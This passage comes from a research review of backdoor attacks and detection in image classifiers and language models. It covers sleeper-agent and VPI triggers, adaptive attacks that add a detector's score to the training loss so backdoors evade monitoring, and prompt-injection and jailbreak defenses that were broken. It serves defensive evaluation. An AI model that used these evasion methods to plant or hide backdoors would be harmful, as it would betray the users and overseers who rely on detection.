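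Here hₗ is the vector of activations in layer *l* at the last word or word fragment of the prompt. The mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ are computed from 200 clean prompts, separately for each number in the vector. Dividing by σₗ gives more weight to numbers that normally vary little. A shift of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations if σₗ is 0.1, but as half a standard deviation if σₗ is 1. The method combines the scores from all layers into one distance, D, and the system refuses to answer if D is above a threshold.

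The tests covered seven attacks on two tasks in each of four models, for 56 combinations. The attacks made the models refuse requests or give negative answers. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) with the detector in place.

| Model | ASR, all 14 combinations | ASR, failed case left out | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
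| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

The paper's headline averages for Llama-3 and the larger Qwen model each leave out one combination in which the attack still succeeded about 77% of the time. Min, Pham and Sun argue that these two models behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, so their backdoors weren't hidden. Ordinary testing might well catch such a model, but a user relying on this detector alone would not have been protected, so the averages over all combinations also matter.

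The false positive rate is a larger practical problem. The system would refuse roughly one ordinary prompt in seven, although its designers aimed for one in ten. The 200 clean prompts also have to match the model's actual use, because a general set didn't work for email or questions about code.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole method and added λ · D(x) to the training loss on triggered prompts. The test used Llama-3, the negative-answer task, and three kinds of trigger: a fixed word (BadNets), a contextual phrase as in *Sleeper Agents*, and an instruction placed before the prompt (VPI).

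| λ | BadNets | Sleeper agent | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

The detector held up fairly well at λ = 2. At λ = 5, it failed against VPI but did little worse against the other two. Testing only up to λ = 2 would have made the detector look completely robust against VPI. Min, Pham and Sun suggest that there is a natural limit to evasion, because stronger pressure to evade the detector would stop the backdoor from working reliably. That may explain the results in the first two columns, but the VPI backdoor kept working on most triggered prompts under the same pressure.

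Monitoring all the layers helped. When the detector monitored only one layer near the end of the network, adaptive attacks kept an ASR between 35.0% and 98.5%. It is harder for an attacker to keep every layer looking normal, but the VPI result shows that an attack can still succeed.

### Reading evasion and attack success together

A detector can appear to fail against an attack that has stopped working. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, provide an example from a related problem, in which the attacker puts a trigger and misleading reasoning into the prompt but leaves the weights unchanged. Their detector checks whether the prompt makes the model's reasoning much more likely than it would otherwise be. For each word or word fragment rₜ in the reasoning, it computes

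sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier reasoning) − log P(rₜ | earlier reasoning)

A score of 3 means that the prompt made the word about 20 times more likely. The detector adds each score to a running total, subtracts 2, and never lets the total fall below zero. With scores of 3, 1, 6 and 7, the total becomes 1, 0, 4 and then 9. The last total exceeds the threshold of 8.5, so the detector flags the answer. It usually takes several surprising words close together to pass the threshold.

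In tests with three attacks, four models and five sets of questions, the AUC was usually close to 1. The detector ignores the first ten steps because the probabilities are unstable there, so Park and colleagues designed an attack that distorts the reasoning from its first premise. The table gives four of the 20 results. In all four cases, the AUC against the standard version of the attack was 1.00.

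| Model and type of question | Change in ASR, points | AUC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, arithmetic | −20.0 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, common sense | −87.2 | 0.46 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, letter puzzles | +29.6 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B, multi-step | +2.8 | 0.81 | 24.8% |

In the second row, the detector did no better than guessing, but the attack's ASR fell by 87.2 points, to at most 12.8%, so an attacker would gain little by evading detection this way. The AUC is also uncertain because Park and colleagues apparently scored the detector only on successful attacks. If they made 500 attempts, as in their main tests, the AUC is based on at most 64 successful attacks.

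Park and colleagues conclude that their detector forces attackers to choose between stealth and effectiveness. The fourth row is a counterexample, because detection fell sharply while the attack became slightly more successful. The new attack was also weaker than the standard one in 18 of the 20 combinations, including several where the detector still caught nearly everything. On one set of arithmetic questions, for example, the ASR for Qwen3 8B fell by 57.2 points while the AUC stayed at 1.00. Much of the lost success may therefore be due to poor attack design rather than the effort to evade detection.

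### Evasion without a loss of attack success

Khilar's detector provides a clearer case of evasion without a trade-off. It looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The defender subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even when there is no backdoor, so the defender compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

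z = (token's score − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The detector's guess is the token with the highest *z*. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate test, a version that flags whole models flagged none of six clean ones.

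Khilar then added the detector's statistic to the training loss. The detector failed on all eight models, across four levels of evasion pressure. The ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. A second attack avoided changing the early layers that the detector examines and filled them with random noise. It also evaded detection in all eight models without reducing the ASR, although filling the layers differently destroyed the backdoor in four of the eight.

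The attacker may have given up so little because the detector examines a side effect of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. An attacker can remove such a side effect without disabling the backdoor. Activations may be harder to disguise because the model uses them to produce its answer, which could explain the losses in Haselhorst and colleagues' test. With the VPI backdoor, however, the attacker could disguise them without losing much.

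### Why an outsider's test is stronger evidence

Researchers independent of these detectors' designers have also trained backdoored models that activation-based detectors failed to flag. Their results deserve more weight than a designer's report that an adaptive attack failed. A designer chooses the attack, its strength and when to stop, and the defense looks better if the attack fails. An outsider trying to break the defense has a reason to keep changing the attack until it works.

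The tests above have obvious gaps of this kind. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one form of evasion loss on one backdoor, and Park and colleagues tried one way of rewriting the prompt. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in the tests that designers ran on their own defenses against adversarial examples.

The concern is much smaller when designers break their own detector. Khilar had no incentive to exaggerate the attack's success, and one working attack is enough to show that the detector can fail. For the same reasons, the VPI result is stronger evidence about convergence fingerprints than the attacks that failed in the same experiment.

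## What the cases show about claims of successful detection

The table lists one defense from each of the nine cases. The early result is how well the defense worked, or was expected to work, before anyone tested it against the kind of attack that broke it.

| Defense | What it assumed | Early result | Result under the attack that broke it | Access the attacker needed | Cost to the attack | Later reply |
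|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small trigger works on every image | Flagged all six backdoored models | Input-aware triggers: no model flagged, ASR above 99% | Control of training | No single sticker to reuse | Searches beyond pixels, such as BTI-DBF |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned images form their own cluster | Removed at least 96% of the poison from six attacks | Adaptive-Patch: removed none, ASR 94.8% after retraining | Poisoned data only | Three times as many altered images | TED-LaST, which checks inputs at run time |
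| CLP | A few channels amplify the trigger | Cut the average ASR of seven attacks to 2.8% | Grond: ASR 87.9% | Control of training | Weaker on some datasets | Other purification methods, on some networks |
| FST | A low ASR means the backdoor is gone | ASR 0.8% or less | Retuning: ASR 85–100% | The purified weights and a few poisoned images | Needs access again after the defense | PAM and BI-BAU, with mixed results |
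| Search for unintended triggers | Poisoned training leaves side effects | Found patterns that worked on 44–97% of images | Handcrafted weights: 13–19% | The finished weights and a few images | Up to three points of clean accuracy | Comparing the file with a trusted hash |
| Retraining from scratch | The backdoor is in the weights | Removed BadNets and handcrafted backdoors | Architectural backdoor: accuracy still fell to chance | The network's design | No choice of wrong answer, until later designs | Inspecting the compiled graph |
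| Fine-tuning a language model | New training overwrites the backdoor | Cut the ASR of BadNets-style backdoors below 30% | P-Trojan: ASR 99–100% | Control of the released model | Easy to detect from activations | Unlearning a second, known backdoor (untested on P-Trojan) |
| Distillation on clean data | A student can't learn a trigger it never sees | Researchers proposed it as a cure | Student ASR 77–99.9%, teacher 1.5% | Control of the teacher's training | 1.6 points of clean accuracy | Testing every student |
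| Khilar's weight scan | Fine-tuning marks the trigger's tokens | Found part of the trigger for all 14 backdoors | Training against the scan: missed all eight, ASR 100% | Control of fine-tuning | None measured | None reported |

### What recurs and what differs

Each defense relied on a property that its designers had seen in existing backdoors or expected them to have, and each attacker built a backdoor without that property. None of these attacks showed that an early result was wrong.

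The cases differ most in the access the attacker needed. Only SPECTRE was evaded by an attacker who could only alter training data. In the other cases, the attacker supplied the model, its weights or its design, or obtained the weights after purification. A company that collects outside data but trains its own network design with trusted software is therefore less exposed to these attacks than someone who downloads a finished model.

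Some of these attacks' weaknesses matter only if the defender runs a second check. P-Trojan, for example, survived fine-tuning, but a detector that examines activations caught nearly all of its triggered inputs.

In three of the replies, defenders use a different method instead of improving the defense that failed. They compare a file with a trusted hash, inspect the compiled graph, or test the finished student model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection (text that hijacks a language model's instructions), argues that defenses survive adaptive attacks when they depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where content came from. The trusted hash fits this description well.

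### What 183 defense papers tested

Abad and colleagues recorded whether the designers in each of the 183 papers they reviewed had tested against an adaptive attacker. About 58% of the papers, or roughly 106, considered one (around 55% of those at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences), so the review's introduction can't be right that designers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defense. The count is better evidence because it comes from checking each paper. It may still overstate how well defenses are tested, since it doesn't measure how strong the tests were.

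The review also gives two versions of its dataset figure, reporting in the introduction that over 73% of defenses use MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 and in the conclusion that 73% use only those two. The first version is safer, because most papers use about three datasets. Full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and over a million photographs, appears in about 20% of papers.

The choice of attacks is narrow too. The newest of the five attacks that designers use most often dates from 2021. Only nine papers report how well the attacks were hidden, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a detector found a concealed backdoor or an obvious one. Fewer than half the papers at either kind of conference list clean accuracy among their measures, and without it a defense that ruins the model can look like a success.

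### Re-tests with published attacks

Abad and colleagues then re-tested 16 defenses on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, using four network designs and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR for four of the defenses, averaged over attacks and networks. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data. With no attack or defense, clean accuracy averages about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

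| Defense | CIFAR-100, no poison (accuracy only) | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | ImageNet, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |

Metasift did best on ImageNet and badly on CIFAR-100, where it ruined even models without a backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation did the reverse. It left ImageNet models with 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, so their 50% ASR probably doesn't mean that the backdoor half worked. A model that gives every image the same answer has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise.

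These results show that defenses often fail to generalize, but not how they would perform against an informed attacker. The review describes the attacks in its re-tests as adaptive, but all five (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) had been published earlier, and the reviewers didn't tune any of them to the defense it faced. They also ran every defense with its default settings, which they think probably understates how well several of them work.

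Some of the attacks didn't work even without a defense. AdvDoor's average attack success rate (ASR) was below 6% on MNIST and below 0.1% on ImageNet, and Narcissus stayed below 2% on both. A low ASR after a defense doesn't show that the defense worked in those cases, and the reviewers left some of them out of their comparisons. They also complain that many defense papers don't report the ASR without the defense, which readers need to tell whether the attack worked in the first place.

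A single good run is also weak evidence that a defense works. When the reviewers repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half the defenses.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reports 122,236 experiments on 16 methods for removing backdoors, using eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. Most of the newer methods did not clearly improve on two early ones in overall performance or consistency. The methods' designers had reported good results, but usually on a limited range of attacks and networks.

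### How an adaptive test can be too weak

When a designer tries an adaptive attack on a defense and it fails, how much that shows about the defense depends on how good the attack was. *Beyond Pattern Matching* summarizes two re-tests of published defenses for language models. In one, adaptive attacks got past all eight defenses against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. In the other, they got past 12 defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training), with success rates above 90%. Those attackers changed the prompt rather than planting a backdoor, so the figures don't carry over to backdoors, but they show how much worse a defense can do against a determined attacker than in its published results.

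Some attacks fail because the tester stops too early. Tan and Shokri needed 30 passes through the training data to evade two filters but 1,000 to make the same kind of backdoor resist pruning. If they had stopped at 30, they would have concluded that pruning withstood the attack. A tester can guard against this by putting more effort into the attack and checking whether it keeps improving. If it does, the last result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

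Many adaptive tests add one penalty, the detector's score multiplied by a weight λ, to the attacker's training loss. The test's result then depends on λ. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect on training, and if it is too large, the model may never learn the backdoor. Convergence fingerprints, for instance, stopped one backdoor completely at λ = 2 but mostly failed against it at λ = 5.

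The penalty can also fail for a technical reason. Training follows gradients, so it can lower a score only if tiny changes in the weights change the score. TED-LaST uses the rank of an input's nearest neighbor from the predicted class. This rank is a whole number, so it changes in jumps, such as from 40 to 39, and most tiny changes in the weights leave it the same. A penalty based on it would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so would not affect training. A designer who tried this could report that the defense had resisted an adaptive attack, when the attack had not adapted to the defense at all. An informed attacker would replace the rank with a smooth quantity that tends to change with it, such as a distance.

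Mo and colleagues didn't test TED-LaST against such a penalty. Their adaptive attacks only combine known ways of poisoning data. An attacker who can only contribute data is a realistic opponent for a company that trains its own network. But someone might also use TED-LaST to monitor a downloaded model, whose supplier controlled its training, and tests with poisoned data alone are weak evidence about that case. Combining correctly labeled triggers with partial triggers hid the CIFAR-10 backdoor better but also weakened it. It worked on 69.7% of triggered images, compared with 99.8% for a simple patch.

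### What twelve successes can prove

Suppose a defense stops 12 attacks out of 12, and that the tester drew them independently and at random from some population of attacks. If the defense fails on a share *p* of that population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A defense with a perfect score could therefore still fail on up to about 22% of such attacks. The tester would need 59 successes in a row to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

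Real tests of detectors give weaker guarantees than tests on randomly drawn attacks would, because researchers pick well-known attacks with available code. Many of those attacks are related. Nguyen and Tran, for example, designed both WaNet and the input-aware trigger attack.

More importantly, the bound doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which draft to use. Someone who can run the defense privately can discard every draft it catches. If 22% of drafts get through, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who studies the defense can search directly for cases where it fails instead of drawing at random.

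In tests by Xu and Koffas, FT-SAM stopped all 12 published attacks on CIFAR-10 but not Grond, which they designed with defenses of this kind in mind. Its success against published attacks also didn't fully carry over to the 200-class ImageNet subset, where three of the eight they tried kept an attack success rate above 75% after FT-SAM: AdvDoor, Narcissus (83.4%) and SSDT (76.0%). They had shortened the FT-SAM run on that dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

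### The bias toward broken defenses

The published record is also biased against defenses. Researchers can publish an attack that defeats a well-known defense, but failed attempts usually go unpublished, and nobody knows how many there are. A defense that several groups failed to break may therefore look the same as one that nobody tried to break.

Reviewers may also be less strict with attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues this about attacks that use adversarial examples. In one of its examples, attacking a healthcare system would require help from the technical staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

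*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared published poisoning attacks under the same conditions. When the attacker had no access to the victim's model, three of them succeeded less than 20% of the time. Success also depended on the size of the patch, which was 3 × 3 pixels in one original paper and 8 × 8 in another, so the published success rates weren't comparable.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) found something similar when several organizations train one model together, each holding different information about the same people. On one dataset, only one of nine attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%, and six were below 8%. The paper concludes that these attacks are less impressive than reported.

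A poor re-test can understate how well an attack works, just as default settings can understate how well a defense works. AdvDoor almost never worked when Abad and colleagues tested it on the full ImageNet dataset, but Xu and Koffas measured an attack success rate of 100% on the 200-class subset. The attack may not scale to 1,000 classes, or Abad and colleagues may not have set it up well.

An attack's success against a defense can also be exaggerated when the attacker needs more access than the defense assumed. Tan and Shokri's attack doesn't threaten a defender who trains the network that the filters examine. Such an attack exposes a real gap in the user's protection, but the defense still works as promised under its designers' assumptions. CLP's failure against Grond is limited in the same way, since CLP stopped the version of Grond that only poisons data.

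Papers on new defenses can also understate older ones. Qi and colleagues found that STRIP flagged 99% of inputs with the Adaptive-Patch trigger, at a false positive rate of 10%. Mo and colleagues tested STRIP against the same attack on CIFAR-10 and reported a precision of 16.7% and an F1 score of 1.9%, which implies that it caught only about 1% of triggered inputs. They set the false positive rate of their own defense, TED-LaST, at 5%. If they held STRIP to a similar limit, that would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The higher figure is somewhat more credible because Qi and colleagues were reporting a weakness in their own attack, while Mo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own defense. Only a third test with the same models could settle which figure is right.

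### Re-tests that favored a defense

Several re-evaluations have supported a defense, at least in part. Xu and Koffas tested confusion training, which uses randomly labeled images to expose poisoned ones, on Adaptive-Patch, an attack against which SPECTRE had removed nothing. At a poison rate of 1%, confusion training found 494 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 570 of the 49,500 others. At 0.3%, it found only 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 3,825, so an attacker could still benefit from poisoning fewer images.

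Their larger comparison also favored defenders, because each of the 12 published attacks failed against at least one defense that changes the model's weights. They had a reason to welcome that result, since it helped justify their own attack, but FT-SAM's near-complete removal of WaNet and the input-aware triggers is hard to dismiss.

The largest outside test came from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020 to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. The organizers tested the teams' detectors on withheld data that the teams couldn't use for tuning. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models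 when the defender had reference models, but it was much less effective on large models.

This supports trigger inversion as a general approach, though not Neural Cleanse in particular. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams needed significant work to adapt them. The program also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit one just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model is wrong about tampering but may have found a real danger, so its false positive rate depends partly on what the tester wants to detect.

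Childress and colleagues criticize TrojAI and similar benchmarks because they change little after release, so a defense tuned to one round can look robust and then fail against a tampered graph or compiler. TrojAI eventually added architectural backdoors and direct changes to weights, which answers part of the criticism. But its rounds still tested detectors on backdoors planted by the organizers, not by an attacker optimizing against a particular team's detector. Childress and colleagues propose annual rounds with new kinds of attack, which would test generalization better but would not replace testing against such an attacker.

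It is hard to find clear cases in which outsiders built a strong attack for a specific backdoor defense and reported that the defense held. Publication bias could explain this even if some defenses do withstand such attacks. Journals and conferences could reduce the uncertainty by publishing failed attacks with enough detail for readers to judge how hard the attackers tried.

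## Whether the contest favors attackers

Published tests can't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, partly because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) described the experimental record as a cat-and-mouse game in which neither side had a clear advantage. That description is about right for attackers who can only alter training data. Supply-chain attackers usually have an advantage, though a smaller one than some of the theory might suggest.

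### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender who assumes nothing about the data can't tell a trigger from an ordinary image feature, such as ears or grass. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained network was then more likely to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. But some cats in real photographs wear hats, and the images alone don't show whether an attacker or the photographer added the hats.

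An attacker may not need to change the training data, because ordinary classifiers can have natural triggers that work much like planted ones. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers toward "deer".

This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it applies to a defender who has only the dataset. A record of who contributed each photograph could still expose an attacker.

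If the argument is right, every detector needs some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favors the given label, on average, for images with a certain feature when k of its training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one more example of it greatly improves a model's answers on images that contain it. A rare dog breed can be a strong feature, while grass is a weak one because another picture of it changes little. A backdoor trigger should be strong because the model has to learn it from few images. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

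To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then removed the most suspicious images, usually 10% of the data, and retrained. In eight tests with BadNets-style and clean-label attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defense called ISPL did slightly better in six of the tests and much worse in one, so the main benefit of the extra computing was more consistent results.

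The assumption failed at first in one test with a poison rate of 5%. Each network trained on half the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers had found the problem by using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't have. They also didn't test Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, whose correctly labeled triggered images should make the trigger a weaker feature.

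### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe detection as a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether the training set is clean or poisoned. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. A standard algorithm trains a network on the set. The detector receives the network and some extra clean examples, then guesses how the coin landed. Its risk is

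risk = ½ · P(wrong if clean) + ½ · P(wrong if poisoned)

Random guessing has a risk of ½. A universal detector must keep its risk at or below some limit α for every allowed pair of distributions P₀ and P_b. A pair is allowed only if the two distributions differ by a minimum amount, because nobody could detect poisoned data that looked exactly like clean data.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector faces some pair of distributions on which it does no better than a coin flip. This holds even if the detector gets the whole training set and an exact description of the clean data. If there are only |X| possible examples, a universal detector needs a training set of at least this size:

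N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √((ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

β sets how much P₀ and P_b may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| Handwritten digits | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Handwritten digits, black and white only | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
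| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2.2 million | 59 |

The theorem rules out universal detection for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, but not for one as small as Iris, which has 150 examples.

They also prove a positive result. A detector that knows the clean distribution can achieve a risk of α if

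α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²)

With ten possible examples, half the data poisoned, and the same α and β as before, 1,062 training examples are enough for universal detection. For Iris, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁴ training examples. The dataset has only 150, so whether it allows universal detection remains open.

The negative result is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns universal detectors, which have to handle every possible kind of clean data as well as every backdoor. Someone protecting a traffic-sign classifier doesn't need a universal detector, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios.

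In one small example, an attacker used knowledge of a detector to evade it. The detector tested whether the distribution of 150 data points along a single direction had changed. The attacker flipped the labels of about half the points and shifted them so that the distribution along that direction stayed the same. The test found no significant change (p = 0.24), although the classifier's decision boundary had moved. A detector that checked a different direction might have caught the change.

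The impossibility result applies even to an attacker who can only poison data, and a supply-chain attacker who can poison the same data can do at least as well.

### A game the defender can sometimes win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change the model in any way, which fits a supply-chain attacker. The defender has the model's full description and must judge one input at a time. The game has four steps:

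1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the allowed models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender uses the suspect model to label a small random sample, then trains a new model on those labels. The sample will probably miss the few inputs the attacker altered, so the new model should answer as the original would. The defender repeats this several times and rejects the given input if most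 of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it.

According to the proof sketch, the defender's probability of failure is at most about 15dε. With d = 100 and ε = 1 in a million, the bound is about 0.15%. But d is usually far larger for neural networks and tends to grow with the number of weights, so for a large network the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

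The general strategy also takes too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the allowed models from examples. No efficient defense exists for programs in general (more exactly, polynomial-size circuits) if certain cryptographic tools exist, including one that scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch, which is faster than learning the tree.

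Defense is possible in this game because the trigger is random, but real attackers usually choose their own. Grond's trigger, for example, is a perturbation that already pushes clean networks toward the target class. A newly trained model might respond to it too, and then the defender would learn nothing from the comparison.

### Undetectable backdoors and what can be done about them

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious supplier can backdoor any classifier so that someone limited to querying it couldn't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. They also proved that for certain simple networks built on random features, even a defender with all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. This second result assumes that certain problems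 about lattices or about hidden groups in random graphs are hard to solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In a simplified example, a model should triple its input and does so except at 7, where the attacker has made it answer 0. The defender can get the correct answer for 7 without giving the model that trigger, by asking it about 12 and 5 and subtracting the answers (36 − 15 = 21).

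This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that connects different inputs. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Tasks such as recognizing photographs or answering questions may not follow such a rule. The paper presents its results only as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

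An attacker who only supplies labeled data is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose trigger is a secret rule. If a network can learn this rule from the attacker's labels, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the network to learn, the backdoor doesn't work.

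Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both sets of models did no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorized many of their training examples instead of learning the rule.

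This helps a defender who has examples known to contain the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack, but most defenders have none. In one series of tests, Kaneko obtained examples by trigger inversion instead. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of a few strings, but mostly failed when the trigger required ten. The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the backdoor on the same kind of inputs that later activate it. Qi and colleagues' attacks use a weaker trigger in training, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although nothing suggests that their triggers are cryptographically hard to learn.

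None of these theorems shows that a practical attacker beats a particular defender. The negative results allow any kind of data, rely on obfuscated programs or apply to unusual networks, and the positive results assume the defender has help that may not be available. The outcome of a real attack depends more on what each side knows, when it has to act and what resources it has.

### Who has to move first

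Attackers can study a published defense before they plant a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues therefore argue that designers should assume the attacker can adapt to the defense but the defense can't adapt in return. This is a sensible rule for testing, but in practice the attacker often has to commit first. Once a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model is public, the attacker can't change existing copies, and defenders can examine them with methods developed after the backdoor was planted.

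WaNet and input-aware triggers evaded Neural Cleanse, but every purification method in the later comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defenses removed them. In these cases, the defender could respond to a finished attack. An attacker who writes prompts can instead adjust each attack to a finished defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Attacker Moves Second* and broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

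Later testing helps most against an attacker who can only tamper with training data. A company that keeps its training data can filter it again and retrain when a better method appears. This helps less if the company keeps collecting data from a source the attacker controls, because the attacker can adapt the next batch. A downloaded model also stays the same, but a supplier who provides regular updates or controls the compiler can respond to new defenses. A purified model can become vulnerable again if the attacker obtains its weights and retunes them. Finding a backdoor later doesn't undo the harm it has already caused.

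Defenders can also gain an advantage by keeping part of their method secret. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that adding random noise to each input can neutralize a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. But an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare a trigger that withstands it. Strong enough noise might still work, though it could also ruin the model's ordinary answers.

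Outsiders can't test a completely secret method. A defender could instead publish a set of checks and randomly choose which ones to run on each model. A data-only attacker would have to prepare for all of them without controlling training. Random selection would help less against a supply-chain attacker, who can train against the whole set and may not need to prepare for every check. Grond's attacker trained against a criterion like CLP's, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoor also survived eight other purification methods.

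### Choosing where to attack, and the cost of hiding

Supply-chain attackers can also choose where to put the backdoor. If customers start checking the weights, an attacker can move to the architecture, the compiler or the code that computes the loss. An attacker who controls only the training data doesn't have these options. Defenders can remove most of this advantage by training a network of their own design with trusted software, which leaves an attacker only the data. This is realistic for a small image classifier, but few organizations can afford to pretrain a large language model, and the ones that do still depend on web text that strangers wrote.

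The common claim that an attacker has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time, is largely true for a popular model, because thousands of people may download it and some won't test it. But one careful user can find the backdoor and warn the others, and the supplier may lose them all. An attacker who only poisons training data usually risks less, because they can often contribute again under another name if the poisoned examples are filtered out. However, each attempt reaches only the models trained on that data.

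Evasion often weakens the backdoor, which helps defenders mainly against attackers who can only poison data. Adaptive-Blend works less reliably than plain Blend, and the version of Grond that only poisons data couldn't withstand CLP. Supply-chain attackers can sometimes hide a backdoor with almost no loss of strength, for example by putting it in the architecture. Fine-tuning language models to evade detection made the backdoor much less reliable in some tests but had no effect on its reliability in others.

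### Combining defenses

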